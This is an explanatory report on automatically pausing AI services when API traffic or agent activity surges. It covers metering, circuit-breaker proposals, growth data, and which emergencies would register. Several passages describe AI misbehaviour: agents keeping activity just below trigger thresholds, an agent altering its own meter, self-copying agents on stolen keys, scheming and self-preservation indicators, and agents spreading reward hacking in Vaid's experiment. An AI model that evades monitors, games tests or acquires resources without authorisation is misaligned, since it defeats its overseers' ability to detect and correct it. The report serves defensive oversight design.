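# Pausing AI automatically when API traffic or agent activity surges

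## What the trigger would count and who has proposed it

A traffic-triggered pause is a proposed safety mechanism for artificial intelligence. The company that runs a model would automatically stop some or all of its service when usage climbs abnormally fast, much as a fuse cuts the current when too much flows through a wire. The pause would guard against two kinds of emergency. People might use a model to cause harm on a large scale, for example by running thousands of hacking agents at once. Or AI systems might begin to act outside anyone's control, which researchers call loss of control, for example by starting ever more copies of themselves. Usage might jump well before any official heard of either problem, and software can respond to the jump immediately.

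Providers, the companies that run AI models and sell or give access to them, already collect the numbers the trigger would use. They measure usage continuously because they have to bill customers and plan computing capacity. Business customers mostly reach the models through an API, the interface through which other software sends requests to a model. They usually pay by the token, the unit of text a model reads or writes, which is about three quarters of an English word. Aggregate traffic is the total of such counts, without the content of anyone's requests.

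A trigger would compare aggregate traffic with a baseline, the traffic the provider would normally expect at that time. When the measured value crosses its threshold, the mechanism trips and the automatic response starts. The response could be a throttle, which slows or caps traffic without stopping it, or a pause, which stops a service or a class of agent activity until someone decides to resume it. A false trip is one that happens without an emergency, and how often false trips happen depends heavily on what the provider counts.

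### One task, several counts

An agent is a model that works through a task over many steps, with software that carries out its instructions. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of several agents working on one job. A user asks for a financial analysis report. Agent A splits up the work. Agent B searches for market news and corporate filings, agent C extracts revenue and income figures from the filings, and agent D runs code to analyse the trends. Agent A then writes the summary. The provider's meters record much more activity than the one message the user sent.

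Each agent works in a loop. The software sends the model its instructions, which is one request. The model replies with a tool call, which is a call for the software to take an outside action, such as running code or opening a web page. The software does it, adds the result to the text so far, and sends the whole text back as a new request. The loop ends when the model replies with an answer instead of a tool call. One continuous run of this loop is an agent session, so the report takes four sessions. A person started one and agent A started the other three.

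Because the model rereads the accumulated text at every step, the number of tokens grows faster than the number of steps. Suppose agent B starts with 2,000 tokens of instructions and each page it opens adds 3,000. Reading five pages takes six requests, which grow from 2,000 tokens to 17,000 and add up to 57,000. Of those, 40,000 are repeats. Providers commonly cache the processed form of repeated text, which saves most of the computing. A meter that includes cached tokens will therefore show more than three times as much traffic as one that leaves them out, for the same work.

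The same arithmetic, ignoring what the model writes, gives the counts for some harmless variations on agent B's job:

| Agent B's job | Requests | Tokens read | Tokens new to the session | Tool calls | Sessions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five pages, one agent | 6 | 57,000 | 17,000 | 5 | 1 |
| Two users want the same job | 12 | 114,000 | 34,000 | 10 | 2 |
| Pages twice as long | 6 | 102,000 | 32,000 | 5 | 1 |
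| Eleven pages instead of five | 12 | 222,000 | 35,000 | 11 | 1 |
| Five agents, one page each | 10 | 35,000 | 25,000 | 5 | 5 |

A software update that gave every page its own agent would multiply sessions by five and cut the tokens read by more than a third. An update that let one agent work through eleven pages would nearly quadruple the tokens without changing the number of sessions. Neither change would make the work more dangerous, but a routine product release like these could set off a trigger that counted only sessions or only tokens.

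Tool calls are the steadiest measure, because they track what agents do outside the model rather than how much text they reread along the way. The provider can count them even when they run on the customer's computers, since the model's request for the tool passes through the provider first. But the count can understate activity, because a single tool call can run a script that opens a thousand pages.

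Sessions are harder to count. API requests often arrive one by one, and the customer's software links them into a session. The provider then has to use a shared account key or repeated opening text to infer which requests belong together. In its own agent products, the provider can count sessions directly.

Agents started by other agents should be counted separately, because this kind of growth can feed itself. The financial report used four agents, three of them started by other agents in the job, for an average of 0.75 new agents per agent. Any finished job with N agents gives (N − 1)/N, which is always below one, and doubling the number of users does not change it. If the average stays above one, the population of agents grows even with no new users. If each agent starts two others once, ten minutes after its own start, one agent leads to 4,096 new ones in the twelfth round, two hours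 later. This ratio and the tool-call count look like the best leading signals for a trigger, with uncached tokens as a measure of computing load. Raw request counts add little to these.

### Demand and served traffic

Most of these counts miss some of the demand when the provider is busy. Demand is what users ask for, and served traffic is the part that the provider has the computing capacity to answer. The two are equal until demand exceeds capacity. Suppose a provider can answer 100 units of traffic a minute and normally answers 80. If demand doubles to 160, the provider serves 100 and refuses 60, so served traffic rises by only 25% while demand rises by 100%. If the provider were already running at full capacity, served traffic would not rise at all, however much demand grew.

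If a provider uses a share u of its capacity at baseline, the traffic it serves can rise by at most 1/u − 1. At 80% use, that limit is 25%, so a threshold set 50% above the baseline would never trip. Demand beyond capacity shows up as refused requests, so the trigger has to count those as well.

Counting refusals can mislead, though, because customers' software usually tries again after a refusal. If each of the 60 refused units is tried four times, the log shows 240 refusals, and adding them to the 100 served units puts demand at 340 when it is really 160. The provider should instead count the distinct tasks waiting, as far as it can identify them. It should also exclude refusals under a rate limit, the cap on what a single customer may use, since one busy customer can hit its cap while half the machines are idle. A breakdown can also cause refusals without a surge. If capacity drops from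 100 to 60 units while demand stays at 80, the provider turns away 20. The provider can distinguish this from a surge only by looking at demand and capacity together.

### The circuit-breaker proposals

The fullest proposal for triggering a pause based on agent activity comes from the same paper as the financial-report example, published in December 2025 by Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind. They worry that artificial general intelligence, a system able to do any task humans routinely perform, might first appear as a group of many specialised agents, none of which has general ability alone. Safety tests on individual agents could miss that. So they propose a market in which agents trade services under fixed rules, including automatic circuit breakers.

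The breakers would trip on live measurements. The paper lists rapid increases in how often agents transact with each other, one group of agents taking an abnormal share of resources, and the rate at which agents create new tools. Responses range from the market raising transaction prices or rate-limiting particular fast-moving agents or sub-markets to pausing all non-essential agent activity across the system. A halt automatically sends the anomaly for analysis, and full operation resumes only after someone has classified it and, if necessary, contained it.

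The paper also describes related controls for runaway growth in capability. The warning signs include how fast an agent generates new ones and sudden jumps in benchmark success, and the response is to quarantine the agents and ration their resources. Tomašev and colleagues expect advanced agents to keep their bursts of activity just below any fixed threshold, and so want the exact trigger conditions hidden from market participants.

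The paper presents its framework as a design for a future web of agents, not for present-day systems. Its proposed market is closed off from the open internet except through monitored gateways, and every agent in it has a tamper-proof identity tied to a legal owner. The operator of such a market can see both sides of every transaction, whereas an API provider sees only the requests that reach its own models. If a customer's agent hires an agent built on a rival's model, the provider sees at most one more tool call. The circuit-breaker passage lists good things to measure, but nobody could put it into use as written because it gives no number for any threshold and does not explain which activity counts as essential.

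Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, makes a more general case for automatic breakers but limits their use more sharply. Gruetzemacher separates accidental loss of control, where many systems interact too fast for people to supervise, from adversarial loss of control, where an AI system actively works against its operators. Breakers suit accidents because the trouble stops once the systems stop interacting, and operators can then reset quickly. Because an adversarial system adapts, Gruetzemacher prefers to respond to it with deliberate steps that stay in force until someone has verified that the threat is gone. Breakers are also generally unsuitable for the most drastic measures, such as shutting down power supplies, because a false positive would do too much damage. The paper does not cover detection, so it does not settle whether traffic or some other measurement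 should trip the breaker.

Gruetzemacher compares AI breakers to stock-market halts. On US exchanges, trading stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 share index falls 7% from the previous day's close. A fall of 13% stops it for another 15 minutes, and a fall of 20% ends trading for the day. The two short halts do not apply in the last 35 minutes of trading. Because the fall is itself the harm, exchanges can apply the rule without knowing why prices are falling. A halt at 7% always interrupts a real 7% loss, even if a false rumour caused it. A jump in AI traffic, however, does no harm by itself. It may be a sign of harm, but it usually means that more people are using the product.

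The comparison fails in other ways too. A stock-market halt covers the whole market, while a pause at one provider leaves the others open. Customers can switch providers through a router, a service that passes requests from one customer to the models of many providers. They can also use an open-weight model, whose files are public, so anyone with the hardware can run it without its maker seeing. After a short halt, a stock exchange reopens at a set time, but the agents in Tomašev and colleagues' market wait for a diagnosis, which could take far longer than 15 minutes.

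### Warning signs other than volume

Other work on AI emergencies mostly watches something else. Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Risk*, a report from the Institute for Security and Technology, adapt a method that intelligence agencies use to warn of coming threats. Their seven indicators of loss of control are all kinds of behaviour:

- scheming, the covert pursuit of goals the operators did not set;
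- manipulation of users or operators;
- deception;
- self-preserving behaviour, such as avoiding shutdown;
- unauthorised acquisition of resources;
- goal misgeneralisation, where a system competently pursues an aim that worked in training and does harm elsewhere;
- drift, a gradual loss of good behaviour over successive deployments.

The accompanying warning levels run from 0, no observed indicators, to 5, where control mechanisms are fundamentally compromised. In between, an analyst raises the level as incidents spread from the laboratory to isolated cases in real use, then to consistent patterns and measurable harm. A single incident can matter a great deal on this scale without affecting traffic much. A model that copied its own files to an outside server would be a serious finding, but might add almost nothing to a traffic count. The unauthorised acquisition of resources comes closest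 to something a meter could detect, but usage totals don't show whether the use was authorised. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues also judge that loss of control will most likely emerge gradually. If they are right, a trigger built for sudden jumps is poorly suited to detecting it.

Chinese emergency planning takes a similar approach. In *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026) describe official guidance that recommends automated real-time monitoring of model inputs and outputs. They also propose that companies watch for suspicious queries and that computing providers watch for signs of AI systems copying themselves. Like a traffic trigger, this monitoring would run continuously, but it would track content and behaviour rather than traffic volume.

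*Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), a report from the research organisation RAND, found no consensus on the best warning signs and no clear thresholds for when an incident should set off an emergency response. Its summary recommends that governments share information, including by tracking computing resources, but does not mention API traffic. The lack of agreed warning signs and thresholds is a real gap, but it does not show that API traffic should be used to fill it.

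Usage data might also have a place in the 2026 plans for slowing AI development. In July, more than 1,000 employees of AI companies asked the US government to back international work on tools for pacing the automation of AI research. Fortune (2026) called their wording careful and slightly vague. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, lists five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators embedded in companies, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and pacing of the frontier. None of them is a traffic threshold. Anthropic, the company Amodei leads, has chosen a time-based limit. It will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve future ones, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026).

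*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that a company log every job on its chips. Entries for customer traffic would include the API key, the time, the model and the number of tokens. Entries for research jobs would also include the agents that the job started. The company would then publish, perhaps every two weeks, how it divided its computing power, and an outside auditor would check the figures. The log would hold much of the data a traffic trigger needs, but Dean and Larsen intend it for verifying a slowdown after the fact, and a report every two weeks is far too slow to catch a surge.

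Under one of these plans, more customer traffic would be safer because it would leave less computing power for building stronger models. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests that the government require companies to devote a minimum share of their computing power, for example 70%, to serving outside customers. A minimum of 100% would amount to a pause in development. A company that met such a rule by winning more customers could set off a simple surge trigger.

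The conflict mostly disappears if the provider meters its customers and its own staff separately. The company's internal agents are the ones that could speed up AI research, so growth in their use means something different from growth in outside use. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) recommends that developers build robust tools to detect internal agents egregiously misusing computing power. With one total for the whole company, ordinary customer demand could hide that misuse.

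### Who has meters and stop buttons now

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 30 widely used agent products as they stood at the end of 2025. Twelve offered no usage monitoring, or only a notice when the user reached the rate limit. Twenty documented some way to pause or stop the agent. Four ran autonomously with no documented stop: Alibaba's MobileAgent, HubSpot Breeze, IBM watsonx and n8n. On business platforms, the only options are sometimes to stop every agent or withdraw the whole deployment, which is a poor fit for a graded response.

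These figures come from public documentation rather than product tests, so the real controls may be better than the documented ones. They also cover only what an agent's user can see and stop, not what the provider of the underlying model can measure. The provider is probably better placed to measure agent activity, because Staufer and colleagues found that nearly all the agents depend on GPT, Claude or Gemini models. A few companies should therefore be able to count most of this traffic, even where an agent's own maker counts nothing.

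### Pause, alert or ignore

Tomašev and colleagues and Gruetzemacher come closest to arguing that traffic should trigger a pause, although neither paper is about API traffic as it is today. The best argument for such a pause is that agents can interact faster than people can follow, so a safeguard that waits for human approval may act only after the damage has spread. Gruetzemacher adds that circuit breakers are politically fairly easy to adopt, since financial markets and power grids already use them. The argument is strongest for brief, narrow halts, because a quick reset limits the harm from a mistaken one.

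Others would use the counts only to alert people, who would then decide whether to pause the AI. FINOS, a foundation that develops open-source standards for the financial industry, takes this approach in *AI System Alerting and Denial of Wallet Monitoring*. Under this control, firms monitor their spending on models and tools and raise an alert when consumption suggests a runaway agent loop or a "denial of wallet" attack, in which someone runs up the victim's bill. The best reason for stopping at an alert is that the same jump can have many causes, as agent B's five pages showed, and a person who can examine the activity behind the total has some chance of telling them apart.

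However, that person has to be ready to act, and an alert is of little use if nobody on duty has the authority to throttle anything. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* describes two 2025 exercises built around a loss-of-control scenario at an AI laboratory. The exercises showed monitoring and response lagging well behind what the models could do.

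The remaining view is that traffic is the wrong signal. The best reason for it is that popular products produce enormous harmless surges, while a theft of model files or one carefully planned attack may need very few requests. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues do not argue against traffic triggers, but their indicators fit this view well. The view is much less persuasive for a runaway loop, where the endless calls and new agents are themselves the malfunction, so a count measures the problem directly.

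## Which emergencies would show in total traffic

An emergency shows up in a provider's total only if the traffic it causes is large compared with everything else the provider serves that day. Rijo (2026) reports in *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* that Google's API was handling nearly 32 billion tokens a minute in October 2026, or about 46 trillion a day. To raise that total by 1%, an emergency would have to use about 460 billion tokens a day.

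A single agent falls far short of this. OpenRouter's *State of AI 2026* (2026), a study of a year's traffic on one large router, classifies API keys (the codes that identify a customer's account) as human or agentic based on their behavior. In October, the average agentic request carried 86,200 tokens, and the median gap between an agentic key's requests was 8.5 seconds. An agent that kept up that pace around the clock would make about 10,000 requests and use about 880 million tokens a day. One such agent would add 0.002% to Google's total, a thousand 1.9%, and ten thousand 19%.

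This is rough arithmetic. It mixes two companies' figures, multiplies an average by a median, and treats one key as one agent, although a key can serve several. The result could easily be wrong by a factor of three, but that would still leave a single agent invisible. For seven kinds of emergency, the answers come out like this:

| Emergency | Would the total move? | Would one account's count move? |
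|---|---|---|
| Runaway loop in one agent | No | Yes, compared with the account's own past |
| Same fault in a widely used agent program | Yes, once several thousand agents are stuck | Yes, but each customer sees only a small problem |
| Agents copying themselves with stolen API keys | Only late | Depends on how busy the key's owner is |
| Automated hacking campaign | Not at the scale seen in 2025 | Probably, though busy customers look similar |
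| Mass copying of a model's abilities through fake accounts | No | Not reliably |
| Model misbehaving inside its own developer | No | Only if it uses a lot of computing power |
| Open-weight model run privately | No | No |

### Faulty agents

In a runaway loop, an agent keeps retrying a failed task because it has no rule for when to stop. An agent stuck overnight would raise usage twelvefold for a customer who normally runs one agent for two hours a day, but by only 0.1% for a customer with a thousand agents running all day. Counting steps within each session works better for large customers. Agentic conversations on OpenRouter averaged 112 turns in October, and a stuck agent would pass ten times that number in under three hours.

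A provider can't rely on one cap set above what anyone could sensibly use, because some people deliberately use enormous amounts. OpenAI's top internal user used 210 billion tokens in one week of March, Fortune (2026) reported. That is 30 billion a day, as much as 34 stuck agents would use. In June, Axios' *Sam Altman dishes on OpenAI's top token user* (2026) quoted the company's chief executive as saying that its top user used about 100 billion a month and that he knew of someone elsewhere who used more. One customer of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, was billed more than $150,000 in a month, according to The Star's *More! More! More! Tech workers max out their AI use* (2026). A stuck agent uses little compared with these people, so the provider has to compare each account with its own history.

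The loop may not be obvious from the customer's bill either. At the $5 per million tokens that Fortune quotes for the model Claude Opus 4.6, a stuck agent would cost about $4,400 a day before any discount for cached text. But the average price for agentic keys on OpenRouter in mid-November was only 12 cents per million tokens. At that price the same loop would cost about $105 a day, which a company could overlook for weeks.

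Now suppose an update to a popular coding agent introduces the fault, and ten thousand copies get stuck on the same afternoon. Google's total traffic would rise by 19% if it had enough spare capacity. If it didn't, Google would serve as many of the extra requests as it could and refuse the rest. Each customer would see one misbehaving agent and probably blame their own set-up, while only the provider could see that it was happening everywhere. Of the seven emergencies, this one is the strongest reason to watch total traffic.

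A count of uncached tokens would understate the fault, because a stuck agent rereads almost the same text at every step. Tool calls would show the fault more clearly. Agentic keys called a tool in 80% of their requests, so ten thousand stuck agents would make about 80 million tool calls a day.

A separate total for each agent program would show the fault sooner still. If a program normally accounts for 2% of a provider's traffic, a fault that raises the provider's total by 1% raises the program's count by 50%. Providers can probably separate traffic this way in many cases, because requests often contain text that identifies the program that sent them. Anthropic's report *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes the Chinese company DeepSeek using such text to pick out people running particular coding tools.

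### Agents that copy themselves

An agent built on a commercial model can copy the software around the model, including its instructions and any notes it has kept, but not the model itself, which stays on the provider's computers. Each copy then needs a way to pay for its requests, such as a stolen API key.

Criminals already run operations on stolen keys. Anthropic describes break-ins by suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding payment. The attackers took a victim's AI keys from its software suppliers, then used one for roughly three weeks to attack other organisations. People directed these attacks, so they are not an example of agents spreading by themselves, but they do suggest that a key's owner can fail to notice, or at least fail to stop, unauthorised use for weeks. That is more likely if the owner is a large company whose own traffic hides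 the extra requests.

Self-copying agents could eventually become numerous enough to raise total traffic noticeably. In the earlier example, each agent starts two new ones after ten minutes, so one agent becomes 511 after 80 minutes and 8,191 after two hours if none stops. If each worked at the pace of a busy agent, 511 agents would add about 1% to Google's traffic and 8,191 would add 16%. Total traffic would therefore barely change until the last few doublings.

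A shortage of keys might stop the growth first, since each key has a rate limit and its owner may cancel it. But Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) mentions a reselling network that managed more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. If each account ran one busy agent, together they would use 38% as many tokens as Google's whole API.

The number of new agents per existing agent is a good warning sign when agents start helpers within one job, but it would probably not reveal this kind of growth. A copy that starts on a different machine with a different customer's key looks to the provider like a different customer starting work. The provider would need other evidence to connect the copy to the original, such as the same unusual instructions appearing under both keys.

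### Hacking campaigns

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected a group using Claude to break into computer networks, and judged that the Chinese state sponsored the group. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) says the group targeted roughly 30 organisations and succeeded against a handful. Claude did 80 to 90% of the hands-on work, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps. At its peak the campaign made thousands of requests, often several a second.

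Those numbers are tiny for a provider. At five requests a second for a full day, which is more than the report describes, the attackers would have used 37 billion tokens, assuming each request was as long as an average agentic request a year later. That is 0.08% of Google's daily traffic in October 2026. A campaign a hundred times as large would add about 8%, and five thousand hacking agents running all day would add less than 10%.

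The attackers' accounts were easier to spot than their share of total traffic. Anthropic calls the request rates physically impossible, meaning no person could have typed so fast, and says the sustained nature of the attack eventually triggered detection. Speed alone would be weaker evidence now, because five requests a second is the pace of about 43 typical agentic keys, and an ordinary-sized software company could have that many running on any working day.

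Hackers can also finish an attack before a slow-moving count shows it. In one of the 2026 cases that Anthropic describes, attackers used one stolen developer credential to gain full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours. In another, attackers stole data in bulk within hours of first getting in. A provider that waited for thousands of agents to appear would have missed both attacks.

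### Copying a model through fake accounts

Distillation means training one model on the answers of another, usually to make a smaller or cheaper model. Companies do this legitimately with their own models, but covertly distilling a competitor's model can transfer valuable abilities without the safeguards that came with them. Anthropic attributes the largest such campaign it has measured to operators affiliated with the Chinese company Alibaba. Anthropic counted over 151 million exchanges (a request and its answer) between May and July 2026. The campaign peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 fraudulent accounts.

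Assuming 10,000 tokens per exchange, 3 million exchanges a day come to 30 billion tokens, or about 0.07% of Google's 46 trillion. This gives only a sense of scale, because the campaign targeted Anthropic, not Google. For a provider handling 15 billion tokens a minute, or 21.6 trillion a day, the share would be about 0.14%. Google's API traffic had grown by 40% in three months, and growth at that rate adds as much daily traffic as the whole campaign in under five hours. OpenAI's top employee used as many tokens per day as the campaign during that week in March.

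The figure of 10,000 tokens per request may well be too low. Requests on OpenRouter averaged about 15,000 tokens over the year, though human keys averaged about 3,500 in October. The Alibaba-linked operators wanted long software tasks and other agent work, so the agentic average of 86,200 might be closer. At that average, the campaign would have used 259 billion tokens on its peak day, or 0.56% of Google's traffic. It would still have had to be about 18 times as large to raise Google's total by 10%.

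The count for each account is no more revealing. Three million exchanges across 3,500 accounts is about 860 each. An agent working at the median pace of an agentic key on OpenRouter makes that many requests in about two hours. A limit low enough to catch the average account in the campaign would also catch anyone who left a coding agent running all morning.

Other campaigns that Anthropic found in 2026 put even less through each account:

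| Company Anthropic holds responsible | Period | Exchanges or requests | Accounts | Per account per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Peak day | Nearly 3 million | More than 3,500 | About 860 |
| Zhipu | Ten days in June | 770,609 | 273 | About 280 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | More than 400,000 | More than 1,500 | About 13 |
| Moonshot | Ten days | Almost 300,000 | 5,380 | About 6 |

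The Zhipu row covers only part of that company's operation, since Anthropic attributed over 3 million exchanges to Zhipu in the same ten days. The last column shows averages, and some accounts in each campaign may have been much busier than others. Even so, about six requests a day is fewer than many people send a chatbot.

The similarity between accounts did stand out. In February, Anthropic described earlier campaigns by the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, which together involved over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 accounts. DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods and sent requests in coordinated patterns. A provider that had already linked such accounts could monitor their combined traffic, which would be far more informative than total traffic or the traffic of any one account. But linking the accounts is the difficult part, and it requires more than measuring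 traffic.

A provider's total traffic can also stay almost the same when operators move requests between models or accounts. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, the operators switched nearly half their traffic to it within 24 hours. Later in the year, when Anthropic banned nearly 5,000 accounts, the Alibaba-linked operators quickly moved their requests to a second set.

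An automatic pause would have helped little here anyway, because people had time to investigate. The peak day of the Alibaba-linked campaign accounted for only about 2% of its exchanges over the three months, so stopping it within minutes rather than within a day would have prevented few of them.

### Inside the developer and on private machines

A model misbehaving inside the company that built it may never show up in customer traffic. Even a separate meter for staff and internal agents would have the same problem with heavy users, since one employee can use 30 billion tokens in a day on work the company encourages. A model might need only a few tool calls to weaken a safety test. An unauthorised training run would use a lot of computing power but generate no API requests, so the company would need to look for it in the record of jobs on its chips. An agent with wide access to internal systems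 might also be able to alter the meter, which is a good reason to keep the record where the agent can't reach it.

Traffic to an open-weight model on private hardware doesn't appear in any provider's count. Such models have become a serious option for agent work. They handled 31% of the tokens on OpenRouter in the first week of December 2025 and 78% in the week of 23 November 2026, although closed models still accounted for nearly three-quarters of the spending. OpenRouter is only part of the market, and it sends requests to commercial hosts, which can meter them. But if the operators of a harmful campaign moved it from an API to their own machines, the provider would at most see a small drop in traffic.

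### Harm that spreads without extra traffic

Some problems can grow while the number of agents stays the same. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) studied how reward hacking, which means cheating on a task to pass an automated check, spreads between AI agents that can see one another's work. Vaid gave agents programming problems with one faulty test that correct code would fail. An honest agent could submit the correct code anyway or report the faulty test. A cheating agent broke the instructions by writing code designed to pass the faulty test.

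Few agents cheated alone, but many did after seeing a teammate get away with it. Among agents that saw an accepted cheat in their team's record, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. When an AI reviewer checked the code, it approved only 1 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of 172 agents that saw a cheat in the record still cheated.

The experiment most relevant to traffic used 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent worked on a problem for five rounds and could see six neighbours' code from the previous round. In each network, Vaid planted one agent that cheated every time. The share of agents cheating rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

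Cheating nearly tripled while the networks stayed at 256 agents. Vaid did not measure traffic, and cheating agents may have used somewhat more or fewer tokens than honest ones. But cheating can spread this way without more requests, because the agents were already reading their neighbours' work and only changed how they used it.

Cheating on a programming test is far less serious than an emergency, and it is unclear how widely the behaviour would spread outside these experiments. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of them, and every task was a programming problem with a faulty test. When the networks moved on to a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied an accepted cheat in 84 attempts and reported the faulty test every time. But if agents in a real company picked up a habit of skipping a safety check in the same way, total traffic would probably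 look normal while the habit spread.

Harming people can also take few tokens. In April 2026 Anthropic found a company using Claude to run fake profiles on more than 20 dating apps. Over two weeks the profiles sent about 2.36 million messages and held conversations with at least 25,000 people. If each message used 3,500 tokens, the average for a human-style request, the operation used about 590 million tokens a day, less than one coding agent running around the clock. Anthropic also flagged a researcher who used Claude for work on adapting bird flu to mammals. The researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks, while a stuck agent makes about 10,000 requests in a day. Anthropic judged that Claude had given mostly clerical help, but a more capable model could give more dangerous help in as few messages.

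### Where the total is a plausible signal

Only emergencies that are fast, widespread and run on commercial services would show in total traffic. An emergency would need about 5,300 busy agents to raise Google's API traffic by 10%. The agents would have to start within hours, because a rise spread over several weeks would look like ordinary growth. They would also have to use the same provider, since dividing them among four providers with as much traffic as Google would add only 2.5% to each.

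A fault in a widely used agent program is the emergency most likely to show in total traffic. It could reach thousands of customers in an afternoon, and no single customer could see how far it had spread. Self-copying agents would show in their later stages, if they found enough API keys and didn't deliberately keep their usage down. A hacking campaign would show only if it were about a hundred times as large as the one Anthropic disclosed in 2025.

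Total traffic is a more useful signal at a smaller provider. At a company with a tenth of Google's traffic, about 530 busy agents would raise the total by 10%, and the self-copying agents in the earlier example would pass that number after about 80 minutes instead of nearly two hours. But a single large customer can also move a small provider's total. A customer using 30 billion tokens a day would add 0.65% at that company, and fifteen such customers would add almost 10% even though nothing was wrong.

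## What normal growth, launches and viral surges look like

About 5,300 busy agents would cause a 10% rise at Google, which is probably smaller than the rise most providers see every weekday morning. A trigger has to allow for that daily rise, as well as the growth of the business and the jumps that follow a launch or a news story.

### Daily and weekly cycles

Traffic rises and falls over the day because people send most of their requests while they are awake, and office workers send theirs during office hours. Customers in many time zones make traffic steadier, but a provider with customers in both Europe and the Americas is likely to be busiest during the few hours when their working days overlap. In March 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude subscribers would use up their allowance faster on weekday mornings, Pacific time, which is late afternoon or evening in Europe.

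Suppose a provider handles 60 units of traffic in its quietest hour, 100 in its busiest and 80 on average. A trigger that compared each hour with the daily average would register a 25% surge every day, and one that compared the busiest hour with the quietest would register 67%. The usual remedy is to compare each hour with the same hour a week earlier. This fails the week after a holiday, when normal traffic looks like a surge because the holiday was so quiet.

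Agents flatten the daily traffic cycle because they can work all night. If people send 100 units at the busiest hour and 40 at the quietest, and agents add a steady 20, the total doubles from 60 to 120 each day. If agents add a steady 200, the total rises only 25%, from 240 to 300. TechRepublic's *OpenAI Hits 1 Billion Active Users, 2 Million Businesses* (2026) reports that work through Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, accounts for 99.8% of the tokens the company's models generate each week for its own use. As agents' share of traffic grows, a daily pattern learned a year ago may be badly out of date. Agents also cause small spikes, because customers often schedule automatic jobs to start exactly on the hour.

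### Growth at OpenAI and Google

OpenAI's API handled about 300 million tokens a minute in 2023 and over 6 billion in October 2025, according to a Coconote transcript of chief executive Sam Altman's conference speech. OpenAI (2025) gives the same 6 billion figure on its conference page. By 31 March 2026, the rate had passed 15 billion (OpenAI, 2026). Traffic grew to 2.5 times its October level in just under six months, or by about 4% a week.

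The company's July figures show more than a billion users and two million businesses, but these counts can't be converted into tokens. TechRepublic reports that people send about 50% more messages a day six months after joining than they did at first, which suggests that usage can grow without new customers.

Google reports its API traffic more regularly. The rate was 7 billion tokens a minute in October 2025 (Pichai, 2025), over 10 billion in February 2026 (Google, *Q4 earnings call*), more than 16 billion by late April (Pichai, 2026, *Q1 2026 earnings call*), roughly 19 billion in May (Google, 2026, *I/O 2026*), about 22 billion in July (Pichai, 2026, *Q2 2026 earnings call*) and nearly 32 billion in October 2026. Traffic therefore grew about 4.6-fold in a year, or 3% a week.

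Growth was less steady than that average suggests. Traffic rose by about 19% in the roughly three weeks between the April and May figures, then by 16% over the next two months. Rounding could explain part of the difference, because "more than 16 billion" might mean 16.9 billion. But a provider that based its forecast on growth in late April and early May would have expected far too much traffic by July, and could have missed a real emergency that kept traffic below the forecast.

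Google also publishes a much larger total that includes its own products. It rose from 9.7 trillion tokens a month in May 2024 to roughly 480 trillion a year later and over 3.2 quadrillion in May 2026, when the API accounted for only about a quarter of it. The total roughly doubled between the figures Google gave in May and June 2025, then rose by another third, to 1.3 quadrillion, by October. The Decoder's *Google boasts 1.3 quadrillion tokens each month* argues that the number mostly reflects computing effort rather than how much people use the products.

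That objection matters for a trigger because a new model can change the number of tokens even when people want the same things done. A model that reasons at length before answering writes far more text per question. Improvements can also lower the count. Changes to how OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol manages its earlier text and reasoning let it score much higher on ARC-AGI-3, a test of reasoning in unfamiliar games, with a sixth of the output tokens. If an update cut a provider's traffic by 30% overnight, traffic would have to rise 43% from the new level just to return to the old baseline.

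### OpenClaw and the doubling of early 2026

The sharpest rise in the public data was on OpenRouter, which handled 6.4 trillion tokens in the first week of January 2026 and 13 trillion in the week ending 9 February. Its volume doubled in about five weeks, growing by 15% a week. *State of AI* (Aubakirova and Midha, 2025) put the platform's earlier volume at roughly 10 trillion tokens a year, less than it handled in that February week.

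Many accounts credit OpenClaw, an open-source agent that spread rapidly in late January. People run it on their own computers and give it instructions through chat apps. OpenClaw has no model of its own, so it sends requests to whichever model the owner has chosen. It also checks for work at regular intervals, which uses tokens even while the owner is asleep.

GPTProto Official, a vendor's account on a site for programmers, describes a chart of OpenClaw's share of OpenRouter's tokens. The share was zero in the week of 22 December, about 1.5% in the week of 12 January and about 0.8% for the rest of January. By mid-February it was 13%, 16 times its level about three weeks earlier, when the product would have appeared to be fading.

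The 13% figure may be quite inaccurate, because it is second-hand and the post at one point describes the same chart as showing Claude Code. Even if it is right, OpenClaw accounts for at most about a quarter of the doubling, since 13% of 13 trillion tokens is 1.7 trillion and the weekly total had risen by 6.6 trillion.

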